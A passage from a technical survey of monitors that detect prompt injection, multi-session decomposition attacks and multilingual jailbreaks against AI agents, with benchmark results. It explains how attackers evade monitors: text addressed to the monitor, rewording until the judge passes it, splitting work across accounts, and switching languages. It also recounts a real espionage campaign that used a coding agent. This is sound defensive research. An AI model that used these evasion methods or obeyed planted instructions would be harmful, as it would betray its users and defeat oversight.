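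*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the passages of retrieved text that most influenced an action. A second model then checks those passages against written rules, so this monitor does read the attacker's text.

The first stage uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. Let $a_i$ be the average attention weight from the tokens of the agent's action to token $i$ of the retrieved text. AgentWatcher scores every stretch of ten tokens:

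$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} a_{i+k}.$$

It takes the three highest-scoring stretches that are far enough apart, along with the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after. The second model therefore reads at most 630 tokens of retrieved text, however much the agent has read. The surrounding text matters because models tend to gather information about a passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, so many words of a planted instruction may have low weights. Splitting the text into fixed blocks would be simpler but could cut an instruction in two.

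In the second stage, a small language model receives the selected passages, a summary of the user's task, the agent's action and the rules. It writes a short explanation before its verdict and quotes any planted instruction it finds. Under the rules, text is an injection if it is meant to divert the agent from the user's task, for example by asking for extra work. Instructions that the task requires and content from a source the user named are exempt. The exemption for named sources prevents many false alarms, but it is hard to apply in the office example. The employee asked for a summary of all the morning's mail, so the stranger's email arguably comes from a source she named.

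On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 22% of tests against an undefended agent and in at most 1% with AgentWatcher. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Most of the protection against attacks seems to come from the second stage, the monitor, because attacks still succeeded in at most 1% of tests when Wang and colleagues gave it the whole context instead of the selected passages. Selecting passages helped more on a code-completion dataset with long inputs, where it cut the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3%.

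Each check took about eight seconds, so the researchers suggest running the monitor only before high-risk actions, such as executing shell commands. The monitor also raised false alarms over ordinary office email. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the monitor flagged an email in which a colleague asked her to buy a light bulb. This is a reasonable mistake, since one person's request to another can look much like an instruction to the agent.

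Wang and colleagues also tried attacks designed with the monitor in mind. Some included text addressed to the monitor, and others were refined by a language model based on the monitor's responses. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 9% of tests with AgentWatcher and in 21% to 60% without it. The result is encouraging, but the tests used the code-completion dataset, where the model has no tools to misuse. The researchers say that defending against strong adaptive attackers remains very difficult.

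### Learning what ordinary runs look like

Calling a language model for every judgement is slow and expensive. Cheaper detectors learn from recorded runs instead. Some learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless work, while others learn only from harmless runs and flag whatever looks different. What they can detect depends largely on how they represent a run, as the office example shows.

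| What the detector records | What it could notice in the office run | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent calls each tool | An outgoing email during a mail summary | The order of calls, the recipient |
| General behaviour, such as the number of steps and the share of calls that change something | A longer run that includes a change | Which tool the agent used, what it sent |
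| The order of calls | An email sent straight after opening a file | The recipient, the contents of the file |
| Patterns in the arguments | An address that the assistant has never used | Whether the user wanted to use a new address |
| Step embeddings | A step whose overall meaning is unusual | Whether that step fits the user's request |

A step embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a step's text, so that similar steps have similar numbers. Abbasi and colleagues built a detector that uses step embeddings, following the published design of an earlier system, DriftNet. A text encoder converts each tool name, its arguments and its output into an embedding, and a small transformer scores the sequence. The embeddings contain more information than tool counts, but they also include whatever the attacker wrote in the tool output.

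Other systems combine several representations. Praetor, for example, checks the arguments of each call and uses an automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them. Abbasi and colleagues also describe Skynet, which represents runs as graphs and learns only from harmless runs.

Detectors that recognise tools by name have trouble with new tools. If a run uses only tools absent from the training data, all its tool counts are zero. A detector that uses the order of calls can replace every unknown tool with the same placeholder, but it cannot then distinguish a calendar from a payment service. The placeholder may also have no learned meaning, because it never appeared in the training data. Step embeddings avoid this problem, since the encoder can place a new tool's description near those of similar tools.

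Even a detector that has seen every tool may learn to recognise particular tasks rather than attacks. Abbasi and colleagues report that, in MCPShield's experiments, splitting training and test data at random raised AUROC by up to 25.8 percentage points compared with a split that kept tasks separate. With the random split, the detector could recognise tasks from details such as the length of a tool's response. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues themselves trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo traces better than chance.

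More fundamentally, none of the trained detectors in the study takes the user's request as input. If payroll staff often email salary files to an outside accountant, a hijacked run that does something similar may look normal. These detectors can therefore support a monitor like AlignmentCheck by finding unusual runs with little compute, but they can't replace its comparison of the agent's actions with the task.

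### One benchmark for two kinds of attack

Most evaluations of monitors cover either injection or decomposition. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark that covers both, with about 6,200 traces. It contains 582 decomposition attacks, a second version of each attack with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless multi-step tasks. In another 2,828 traces, the agent receives a planted instruction, which it obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947. In the remaining 1,644, the agent begins a decomposition attack but then refuses to continue.

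The user requests for the decomposition attacks came from DecomposedHarm. For the injections, the researchers cut off recorded AgentDojo runs right after the planted text reached the agent, or sometimes after the agent's next step. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, then wrote the rest of every trace, including the tool outputs, so no real tool ran.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Three used guard models and the other 14 prompted a language model. The table shows four of the prompted monitors, with Gemma 4 as the language model.

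| Monitor | What it reads | What it rates | AUROC, decomposition | AUROC, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Content | The whole conversation so far | The intent behind all the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Action | The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | The first request and quotes chosen by an earlier model call | How suspicious the agent looks | 0.953 | 0.990 |

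The contrast described earlier is between the content and action monitors' injection scores. On decomposition attacks, the content monitor does best because the harmful goal lies in the user's combined requests. But its lead over the action monitor is only 0.008, so judging the agent's latest action instead works almost as well.

This pattern also holds when models other than Gemma 4 act as the monitor. Across nine models, the content monitor's AUROC on injection ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The action monitor's ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across those nine and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the lowest score coming from a two-billion-parameter model. The question the monitor is asked therefore seems to matter more than the model used, although a very small model still loses some accuracy. Asking one model for longer reasoning produced 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered the AUROC on decomposition.

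Guard models did well on decomposition but less well on injection, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.80 and Qwen3Guard 0.63. None of their categories of harmful content covers an assistant that follows instructions from someone other than its user. Sending an email is usually harmless, so a guard model may not flag it.

### Finding the moment of harm

AUROC and recall give a monitor the same credit whether it flags an attack at the first message or after the data has gone. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful trace. $E$ is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, $O$ is its first commitment to the attacker's overall goal, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call at or after $O$. The harm window is

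$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}], \qquad E \leq O \leq O_{\text{exec}}.$$

In one trace, a user leads the agent through a phishing attack on a company. The agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 67 it says it will mail the stolen financial data to the attacker, and it makes the tool call at message 68. A flag counts as on time if it falls between messages 25 and 68, so flagging the draft would be early and flagging message 71 would be late.

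The interval metric gives a trace a score of 1 if the monitor's first flag, $t^*(\theta)$, falls inside the window, and 0 otherwise. A good monitor should maximise

$$P\big(t^*(\theta) \in W \mid \text{harmful trace}\big)$$

while flagging no more than 10% of harmless traces. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor gets no credit for a well-timed flag that follows an early one.

This is fairly easy for injection attacks, because the agent usually follows the planted text as soon as it reads it. The median window is only two messages, and the action monitor's first flag fell inside the window in 95% of attacks. Decomposition attacks are much harder, even though their median window is ten messages. In the table below, the third column uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data. The fourth column uses thresholds set beforehand on separate harmless traces, with results averaged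 over 500 random splits.

| Monitor | Recall on decomposition | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Content | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Action | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 93% | 50% | 36% |

The last column is closer to what an operator could expect, since an operator can't tune a threshold on future attacks. It also changes the ranking. The single-message monitor has the lowest recall but finds the harm window more often than the action monitor, whose access to the history seems to make it raise alerts sooner.

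Nearly all the badly timed flags came early. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one had no harmful content behind it. The content monitor also loses credit because it often flags the user's request, one message before the agent acts, and the window can only open on an agent message. Counting only its scores for agent messages raises its best result from 17% to 41%.

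The interval metric excludes flags raised before the window, but a company that wants to prevent harm would count a flag on a half-written phishing email as a success. The metric therefore understates how useful these monitors are, and Pramod and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on detection. Early flags are harder to act on, though, because the reviewer sees a draft that could belong to a legitimate training exercise. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window increased the best-threshold results by 14 to 27 percentage points, so many of the early flags came within four messages of it.

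The definition can also end the window too soon. In the office example, the agent commits to the stranger's goal when it opens the salary file at message 4. That is also the first tool call, so the window would end there. A flag on the outgoing email at message 6 would count as late, although it could still stop the leak. This hardly affects the published results, since at most 3% of the decomposition attacks were flagged late.

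### Agents that decline to continue

A monitor that judges actions should be less likely to raise a flag when the agent refuses to do something harmful. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 decomposition attacks up to a chosen point and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. In the strictest version, the agent refuses at $E$, before it has committed to anything harmful, so they count any flag as a false positive.

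With Gemma 4, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these traces, the action monitor 47% and the content monitor about 95%. All three used thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless traces. With most of the other models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces.

The monitors made different mistakes. The content monitor usually gave the refusal a score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation of why the request looked like fraud confirmed that the conversation was about fraud. The action monitor almost never flagged the refusal. Instead, it flagged something earlier in the trace, usually before the agent had a chance to refuse.

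The refusal test and the timing test partly measure the same thing, because each refusal trace shares its opening with a real attack. An action monitor that flags preparation is therefore scored as early in the timing test and as wrong in the refusal test. A company that wants to know about attempted misuse would count many of these flags as correct, as it would with flags on injections that the agent ignores.

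### How far the results carry over

The evidence for watching actions is fairly strong within this benchmark, but several features of the benchmark make the monitors look better than they might in use. The most important is the allowed false-positive rate of 10%, which means up to 100 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless sessions. Few companies could review that many. Pramod and colleagues also considered a limit of 2%, but no threshold met it in five of the six pairings of a monitor (single-message, content or action) with one of the two kinds of attack.

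At the 10% limit, the action monitor's threshold was 8.2 out of 10 for decomposition but 1.2 for injection. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming would have to choose one threshold, but the two high recall figures were measured at different ones. The harmless injection traces are all attacks that the agent resisted, so they provide little evidence about false alarms during ordinary work. All the injections used the same style of planted instruction.

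Gemma 4 wrote all the traces, so monitors might have picked up on its habits. It was given the attacker's goal when it wrote the decomposition traces, which could have left clues in the text. The researchers had it rewrite 50 of them without the goal, and the content monitor's AUROC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. Monitors built on other models gave similar results, which is also reassuring, but only traces from other agents and real tools could settle the question.

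The timing figures also depend on judgements by language models. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful commitment in each decomposition trace. When a second model labelled 40 of these traces, the two chose the same message in 27 cases, and their disagreements were mostly about whether an action was harmful at all. These disagreements make small differences in timing hard to interpret. They matter less for the gap between the content and action monitors on injection, because the injection labels came from a fixed rule.

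The benchmark also has no live attacker who responds to the monitor. In a small exploratory test, Gemma 4 reworded stored attacks to make them look less suspicious while keeping the harmful action. At its usual thresholds, the action monitor missed one of 40 decomposition attacks and none of 40 injection attacks. This was an easy test for a monitor that watches actions, because the attacker could change only the words around them. A real attacker could get the agent to pursue the same goal through different actions.

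## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

In one real campaign, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and spread the work across sessions. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

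The attackers kept the plan in their own software, which divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and sent them to separate Claude agents as routine requests. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software collected the results across sessions and used them to select the next request. A check confined to one session therefore lacked the record of the whole operation that the attackers had.

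It is less clear how Anthropic discovered the campaign. Brown and colleagues attribute the discovery to linking evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", after which its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The investigators must have connected sessions during those ten days, but the first alarm may have come from the volume of activity alone. In a shorter report, Anthropic says the attack peaked at thousands of requests, often several per second. A group that worked more slowly and used more accounts would be much harder to notice, and Anthropic said it was still working on ways to detect large distributed attacks.

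Splitting a harmful project across sessions also gets more of it past the model's own refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same two harmful projects, either whole or in parts, over 1,080 runs. When the whole project arrived in one message, 18.7% of runs produced at least half of the harmful components. This rose to 26% when the parts were spread over the turns of one conversation, and to 37.4% when each part had a new session. A few models, including GPT-5.4, were no more vulnerable to the split version.

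### Grouping similar requests from different users

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor for attacks spread over many accounts. It is stateful (it uses evidence from earlier sessions in later judgements) and online (it judges each request before the request is answered). The pieces of a distributed attack share a target and a purpose, so they tend to resemble one another even when each looks harmless. The design relies on this resemblance. The monitor processes each new request in five steps.

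1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into an embedding, $e_t$.
3. The software compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of similar conversations and picks the closest, $j^{*} = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$. If even the closest is too far away, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
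4. The cluster stores the request with its score, unless it already holds an identical one.
5. If the request is suspicious enough alone, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it. All other requests go through.

The cluster has enough evidence when its $k$ highest scores add up to more than a set level,

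$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > h,$$

and each of the $k$ also exceeds a minimum. Suppose $k = 4$, $h = 1.8$ and the minimum is 0.3, which are invented values. Four accounts each send one request about the same company's payroll server, with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. A monitor that refuses requests at 0.8 would let all four through. Together they total 1.85, so the next similar request goes to the second model, whichever account sends it.

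This sum differs from CUSUM, the running total used within a single conversation, because harmless requests never lower it, so an attacker can't dilute the evidence by mixing in ordinary work. But a busy cluster can reach the threshold by chance, since every harmless request that happens to score 0.45 stays on the list.

The second model, which Brown and colleagues call the cross-context monitor, receives excerpts ranked by suspicion, each with its score and a session identifier. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to evidence repeated within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or patching.

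Clusters matter mainly because they reduce computation. If a provider has stored $N$ conversations, each as $d$ numbers, comparing a new request with all of them takes about $dN$ multiplications, and regrouping everything from scratch takes on the order of $dN^2$. Comparing the request with $M$ cluster centres takes about $dM$, plus a little sorting. With a million conversations, a thousand numbers each and 2,000 clusters (again invented figures), that is two million multiplications instead of a billion, while a full regrouping would need about $10^{15}$. This reduction lasts only if the number of clusters grows more slowly than traffic, so the software merges clusters that repeatedly match the same conversations.

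### How many campaigns it catches, and when

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues first built a distributed attack in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, coordinated several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2 on hard cybersecurity exercises. Each copy saw only its own subtask. The open model solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% of them with this help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed ones.

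The researchers then hid these campaigns in harmless traffic from coding, customer-service and web-browsing agents. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
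| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows probably matter most to an operator. At the same recall, the stateful monitor interrupted about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, while the standard monitor would have interrupted about 2,450. Both recall figures are somewhat inflated, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This may also be why the standard monitor does so much better here than the 20% above.

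Brown and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this plainly. The lead is 6 to 12 percentage points at a ratio of 10 harmless conversations to each harmful one and 11 points at a ratio of 100, but the false-positive rates differ. Both monitors catch fewer campaigns at the higher ratio, though they also raise fewer false alarms. Still, the design gives reason to expect the advantage to narrow. More harmless traffic puts more chance entries into each cluster, so the operator has to raise the threshold, and a small campaign then has to leave more evidence to reach it. A public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a range the experiment doesn't cover.

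Detecting a campaign is of limited use once it has succeeded. Time to detection counts the harmful steps an attacker completes before the monitor flags one. It is zero if the monitor flags the first step, and a missed campaign counts at its full length. At the ratio of 100, Brown and colleagues report 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one, and they base their claim of about 30% earlier detection on these figures. They label the measure a 99th percentile, so it seems to describe the slowest cases, many of them campaigns the monitor missed. Part of the improvement therefore comes from higher recall.

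The two settings may not be equally strict either. The stateful monitor's 25.4 steps came with a 4.30% false-positive rate, but the paper's sentence giving the standard monitor's rate is cut off. The standard monitor's recall at that setting was 68.3%, between the values in the two standard rows for the same ratio, so its false-positive rate was probably between 1.47% and 9.01%. That range is too wide to tell which monitor had the advantage. Twenty-five steps is also a long time. The researchers found that a distributed attack could get through most of an intrusion before a standard monitor reacted, so reacting twelve steps earlier may limit the damage without preventing it.

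The extra checking hardly slows the service. About 99% of requests took roughly as long as with the standard monitor, because they needed only a score and a cluster lookup. The rest took longer because the second model had to read them.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, in one of several published tests with attackers who adapt. They made more than 100,000 attacks over 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues gave them white-box access, which few real attackers would have. The six could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment, and could clear the monitor's memory.

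The researchers found two weaknesses. First, the embeddings depend on wording as well as purpose, so parts of one attack could be assigned to neighbouring clusters, none of which gathered enough evidence to trigger a review. In response, they made the monitor check a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept triggering false alarms for ordinary users. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining entries and passes on only the most suspicious.

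In the exercise, the monitor also caught attacks it wasn't built for. Some of the six used ordinary jailbreaks within a single session. Comparing activity across users helps catch these because an attacker whose jailbreak fails tries a variant, often under a new user ID, and the variants are similar enough to fall into the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas within one conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. Switching to a new account therefore gives this monitor more evidence, although it would defeat a monitor limited to one session.

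Some attackers planted text addressed to the second model in the conversations it would read. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. The team attacked successive versions of the monitor and its findings shaped the last one, so the exercise is better evidence of how the design fails than of how often the finished monitor would fail. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

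### What a monitor should remember

A company with modest traffic might prefer to give a language model all the evidence and let it find the connections, rather than select evidence by similarity. Azarafrooz compared this approach with two others in CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026. It contains 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios resemble attacks in structure, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. Each scenario gives the agent a role and a written policy, and the judge must decide whether the sessions together violate the policy.

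All three judges used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first read each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session looked bad. The second read the full logs of all sessions in order. The third read only selected fragments, kept in a memory with 50 slots.

To select them, the software first has a language model write example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. It embeds these sentences and fits a Gaussian distribution to them, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new message with embedding $x$ then receives the weight

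$$w(x) = \max\!\big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \tau\big).$$

The quadratic term measures how far the message lies from the compliant examples, and it counts a deviation more heavily in directions where those examples vary little. The software sets $\tau$ so that about nine in ten of the examples would receive no weight. Messages with a positive weight enter the memory. If the memory overflows, the software merges two similar entries. The judge then reads the entries in order of weight, starting with the highest.

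Azarafrooz tested the judges on two versions of the attacks. In the original version, every attack contained at least one session that looked suspicious on its own. In the other, a stronger Claude model reworded the suspicious sessions until the session-by-session judge passed them, or gave up after six attempts. It kept the file names, web addresses and tool names that could link the sessions.

| What the judge read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
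|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Rewording reduced the first two judges' recall by nearly half. This is unsurprising for the judge that read sessions separately, since the rewording targeted it. The full-log judge had all the connecting details but still accepted the claim that each session was authorised work. The longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window, so length does not explain the failure.

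Nearly all of the fragment memory's advantage came from keeping visible clues from getting lost among ordinary sessions. It barely helped the judge recognise attacks in which each session looked innocent by itself. In 12 of the 26 reworded attacks, no single session looked suspicious any longer, so catching them required linking sessions. (The paper also gives this number as 14, which doesn't fit its own results.) The judge with selected fragments caught 6 of these 12, and the full-log judge caught 5. In the other 14, at least one session still looked suspicious, and the judge with selected fragments caught 13, compared with 8 for the full-log judge.

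The test also provides little evidence about the effect of limiting memory. No attack scenario contained more than 40 messages, so a memory with room for 50 never had to discard any. The experiment measures the combined effect of the filter that decides which messages enter memory and the instructions adapted to the filtered text.

CSTM-Bench is small, and Azarafrooz, who works for the security vendor Intrinsec AI, asks readers to treat every number as directional. With 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall on reworded attacks is about 54% to 86% for the fragment judge and 32% to 68% for the full-log judge. The judges and the rewording model are all Claude models, so other models might respond differently to the same cover stories.

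Isak and Dressman tested what happens when a memory fills up. Their detector, built on the same principle, keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. When they repeated the messages of one attack session, recall held up at fifteen copies but dropped to 44% at twenty, probably because the copies had displaced other evidence. Removing duplicates, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, would help against exact copies.

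Their own detector, Magnet, avoids the problem by recording what each user has obtained instead of storing messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session $j$, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and fills in a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$, with a one for each component the session produced. The user's inventory is the combination of all the rows,

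$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts as present if any session produced it. The software flags a user whose inventory contains a set fraction of the components of any listed attack. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing and remove nothing. If someone had listed the two department totals that reveal a colleague's salary, Magnet could flag the employee even if she requested them a month apart.

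On 336 scenarios, Magnet had 75.0% recall, the detector with 20 messages had 72.0%, and one that judged sessions separately had 44.6%. All three had a precision of about 95%. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but the three-point difference between Magnet and the 20-message detector is too small to choose between them. Isak and Dressman also argue that a compressed memory loses attacks among harmless sessions, but when they added such sessions, none of the detectors' results changed much.

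Magnet can recognise only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance, and it was tested on only two kinds of attack, from attackers who each used a single user ID. Because its records are permanent, errors also accumulate for long-standing users. Suppose the language model wrongly attributes a particular component to a user in 0.5% of sessions. After 200 sessions, there is a 63% chance that the component is in that user's inventory. An operator could let old entries expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

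### Innocent users who look coordinated

All of these monitors keep records about people who have done nothing wrong. Brown and colleagues' design puts excerpts from one person's conversation into the prompt used to decide whether to refuse someone else's request. The paper doesn't discuss the privacy of this arrangement. Magnet can discard the conversations but keeps a lasting profile of each user under a label such as phishing. Employees may expect their company to check how they use an office assistant. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about an illness or a lawsuit have more reason to object, especially if a provider keeps their words because a stranger asked something similar.

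In the preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) warns that pooling every user's queries can open side channels, which are indirect routes for information to leak. In principle, if a refusal depends on what other people have asked, the person refused learns something about them. The preprint concerns a different misuse, in which someone collects a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy, but the problem of linking accounts by what they ask is much the same.

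The risk of linking innocent people follows from how such monitors work. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts will always find some, because a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. It can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group. Khilar turns this into a limit on recall. Suppose innocent groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the monitor flags such behaviour with probability $\beta$. It then raises false alarms in at least $\pi\beta$ of weeks. An operator who tolerates false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks must therefore accept

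$$\beta \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

Suppose harmless activity that the monitor can't distinguish from an attack campaign appears in one week out of ten, and the operator tolerates a false alarm in one week out of a hundred. The monitor can then flag at most one in ten of these lookalikes, so it can catch at most 10% of the campaigns they resemble, however good its model is.

Khilar tested several detectors on real chatbot conversations, with simulated campaigns added. The best detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But when an innocent group ran a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, as a team evaluating a model might, one of these detectors raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for a simulated campaign. The campaigns also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, and when their share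 was 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. A threshold also doesn't stay right for long, because one measure of how closely ordinary users' queries moved together roughly doubled between two periods of the same data.

Security teams that test their own systems from several accounts are the most obvious group that monitoring could mistake for cyberattackers, and GTG-1002's operators claimed to be doing such testing. The false-positive rates that Brown and colleagues report probably understate the risk of this mistake. Their harmless traffic came mostly from programming, customer service and browsing, and their policy counted cybersecurity exercises as misuse, although students and professionals practise on them. They chose the policy for the experiment and say it can block legitimate defensive work.

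Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before anyone loses access. Reviewers would have a useful starting point, because when one of the detectors fired, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. However, it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Comparing queries worked much better when some of the accounts were already known from other evidence. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify through payment or network records, this method recovered 96% to 100% of them. Starting from known accounts would also reduce how often a provider compares strangers' conversations without prior suspicion. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and its thresholds were chosen with knowledge of the test data.

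Even this may fail when the traffic comes from real people. Khilar cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six requests per account per day. If those requests resemble everyone else's, a monitor that reads only the requests cannot distinguish these accounts from ordinary ones.

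## Detecting attacks in many languages

A large language model working as an office assistant can usually read messages in Polish, Chinese and Spanish, but its monitor is often a smaller model trained mainly on English attacks. An attacker can exploit this by writing in a language that the agent understands better than the monitor does. Several detectors catch most such attacks in tests on single prompts. But many of those tests rely on machine translation, and very few tests cover a whole conversation with an agent.

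### How a change of language weakens a monitor

The most obvious cause is a shortage of examples. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, which found that even Chinese and Arabic were under-represented by a factor of five to ten. Researchers largely ignored low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. A classifier trained mostly on English data may learn to recognise the phrases that English-speaking attackers use, but translation removes those phrases without changing the request.

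Tokenisation can also make attacks in some languages harder to detect. A tokeniser built mainly from English text gives common English words one token each but splits words in many other scripts into small fragments. Few of these fragments appear in the monitor's training data, and the extra tokens use up more of its input limit. Hu and colleagues' detector, for example, reads at most 256 tokens of each message. If a hypothetical message took 200 tokens in English and 500 in Burmese, the detector would miss almost half of the Burmese version.

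Scores can also shift between languages, so that a threshold set on English doesn't suit other languages. Alanova and colleagues scored prompts by their similarity to known English attacks and ran the same test on machine translations. The results below appear to come from a single threshold for all languages.

| Language of the prompts | Translation program | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
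|---|---|---|---|
| English | none | 98% | 80% |
| Russian | Google Translate | 91% | 55% |
| Chinese | Google Translate | 89% | 52% |
| Arabic | Google Translate | 83% | 46% |
| Arabic | M2M100, a small open model | 70% | 29% |

The detector was almost as good at ranking attacks above harmless prompts in Arabic (AUROC 0.78 with Google Translate) as in English (0.83). Translation mostly lowered the scores of both kinds of prompt, so fewer of either reached the threshold. An operator could correct much of this by setting a separate threshold for each language. But setting one at a 1% false-positive rate takes hundreds of harmless prompts in that language, which a company with only a few Zulu-speaking customers won't have.

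Mixing languages in a prompt also makes attacks harder to detect. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on harmful prompts that switched between languages and on harmful prompts surrounded by harmless text in low-resource languages. The surrounding text reduced the average F1 score of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, from 0.77 to 0.09. Switching languages reduced the score of another guard model, Aegis 2.0, from 0.87 to 0.46.

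An attacker can also change language between messages. The employee who works out a colleague's salary could ask for the first pay total in English and the second in Zulu. To catch her, a monitor that scores the whole conversation would have to recognise that both requests concern the same department. A running total such as CUSUM would have a further problem, because the scores for the two languages may not be on the same scale.

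### Compliance and detection are separate questions

Much of the research on languages measures how often a model gives harmful answers, not how often a monitor detects the attempt to elicit them. A missed attack is dangerous when the agent handles the language well and the monitor doesn't. If the agent can't follow a planted instruction in Telugu, for example, the company isn't harmed when the monitor misses it.

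*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, November 2025) mainly studied whether models comply with harmful requests, testing six models on 720 requests in ten languages. On the 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of plain requests in English and 50% in Telugu. When the researchers added a jailbreak prompt designed to suppress refusals, the rate was higher in English (94.5%) than in Telugu (60%). They suggest that models may understand the jailbreak prompt better in languages they know well.

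This reversal didn't occur with every model. The same jailbreak never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, but it worked in 45% of cases in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Against GPT-4o, it worked in 15% of cases in English and 82% in Bengali. So a company can't rely on monitoring only one group of risky languages. GPT-4o graded the answers, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili, so the Swahili figures are less certain.

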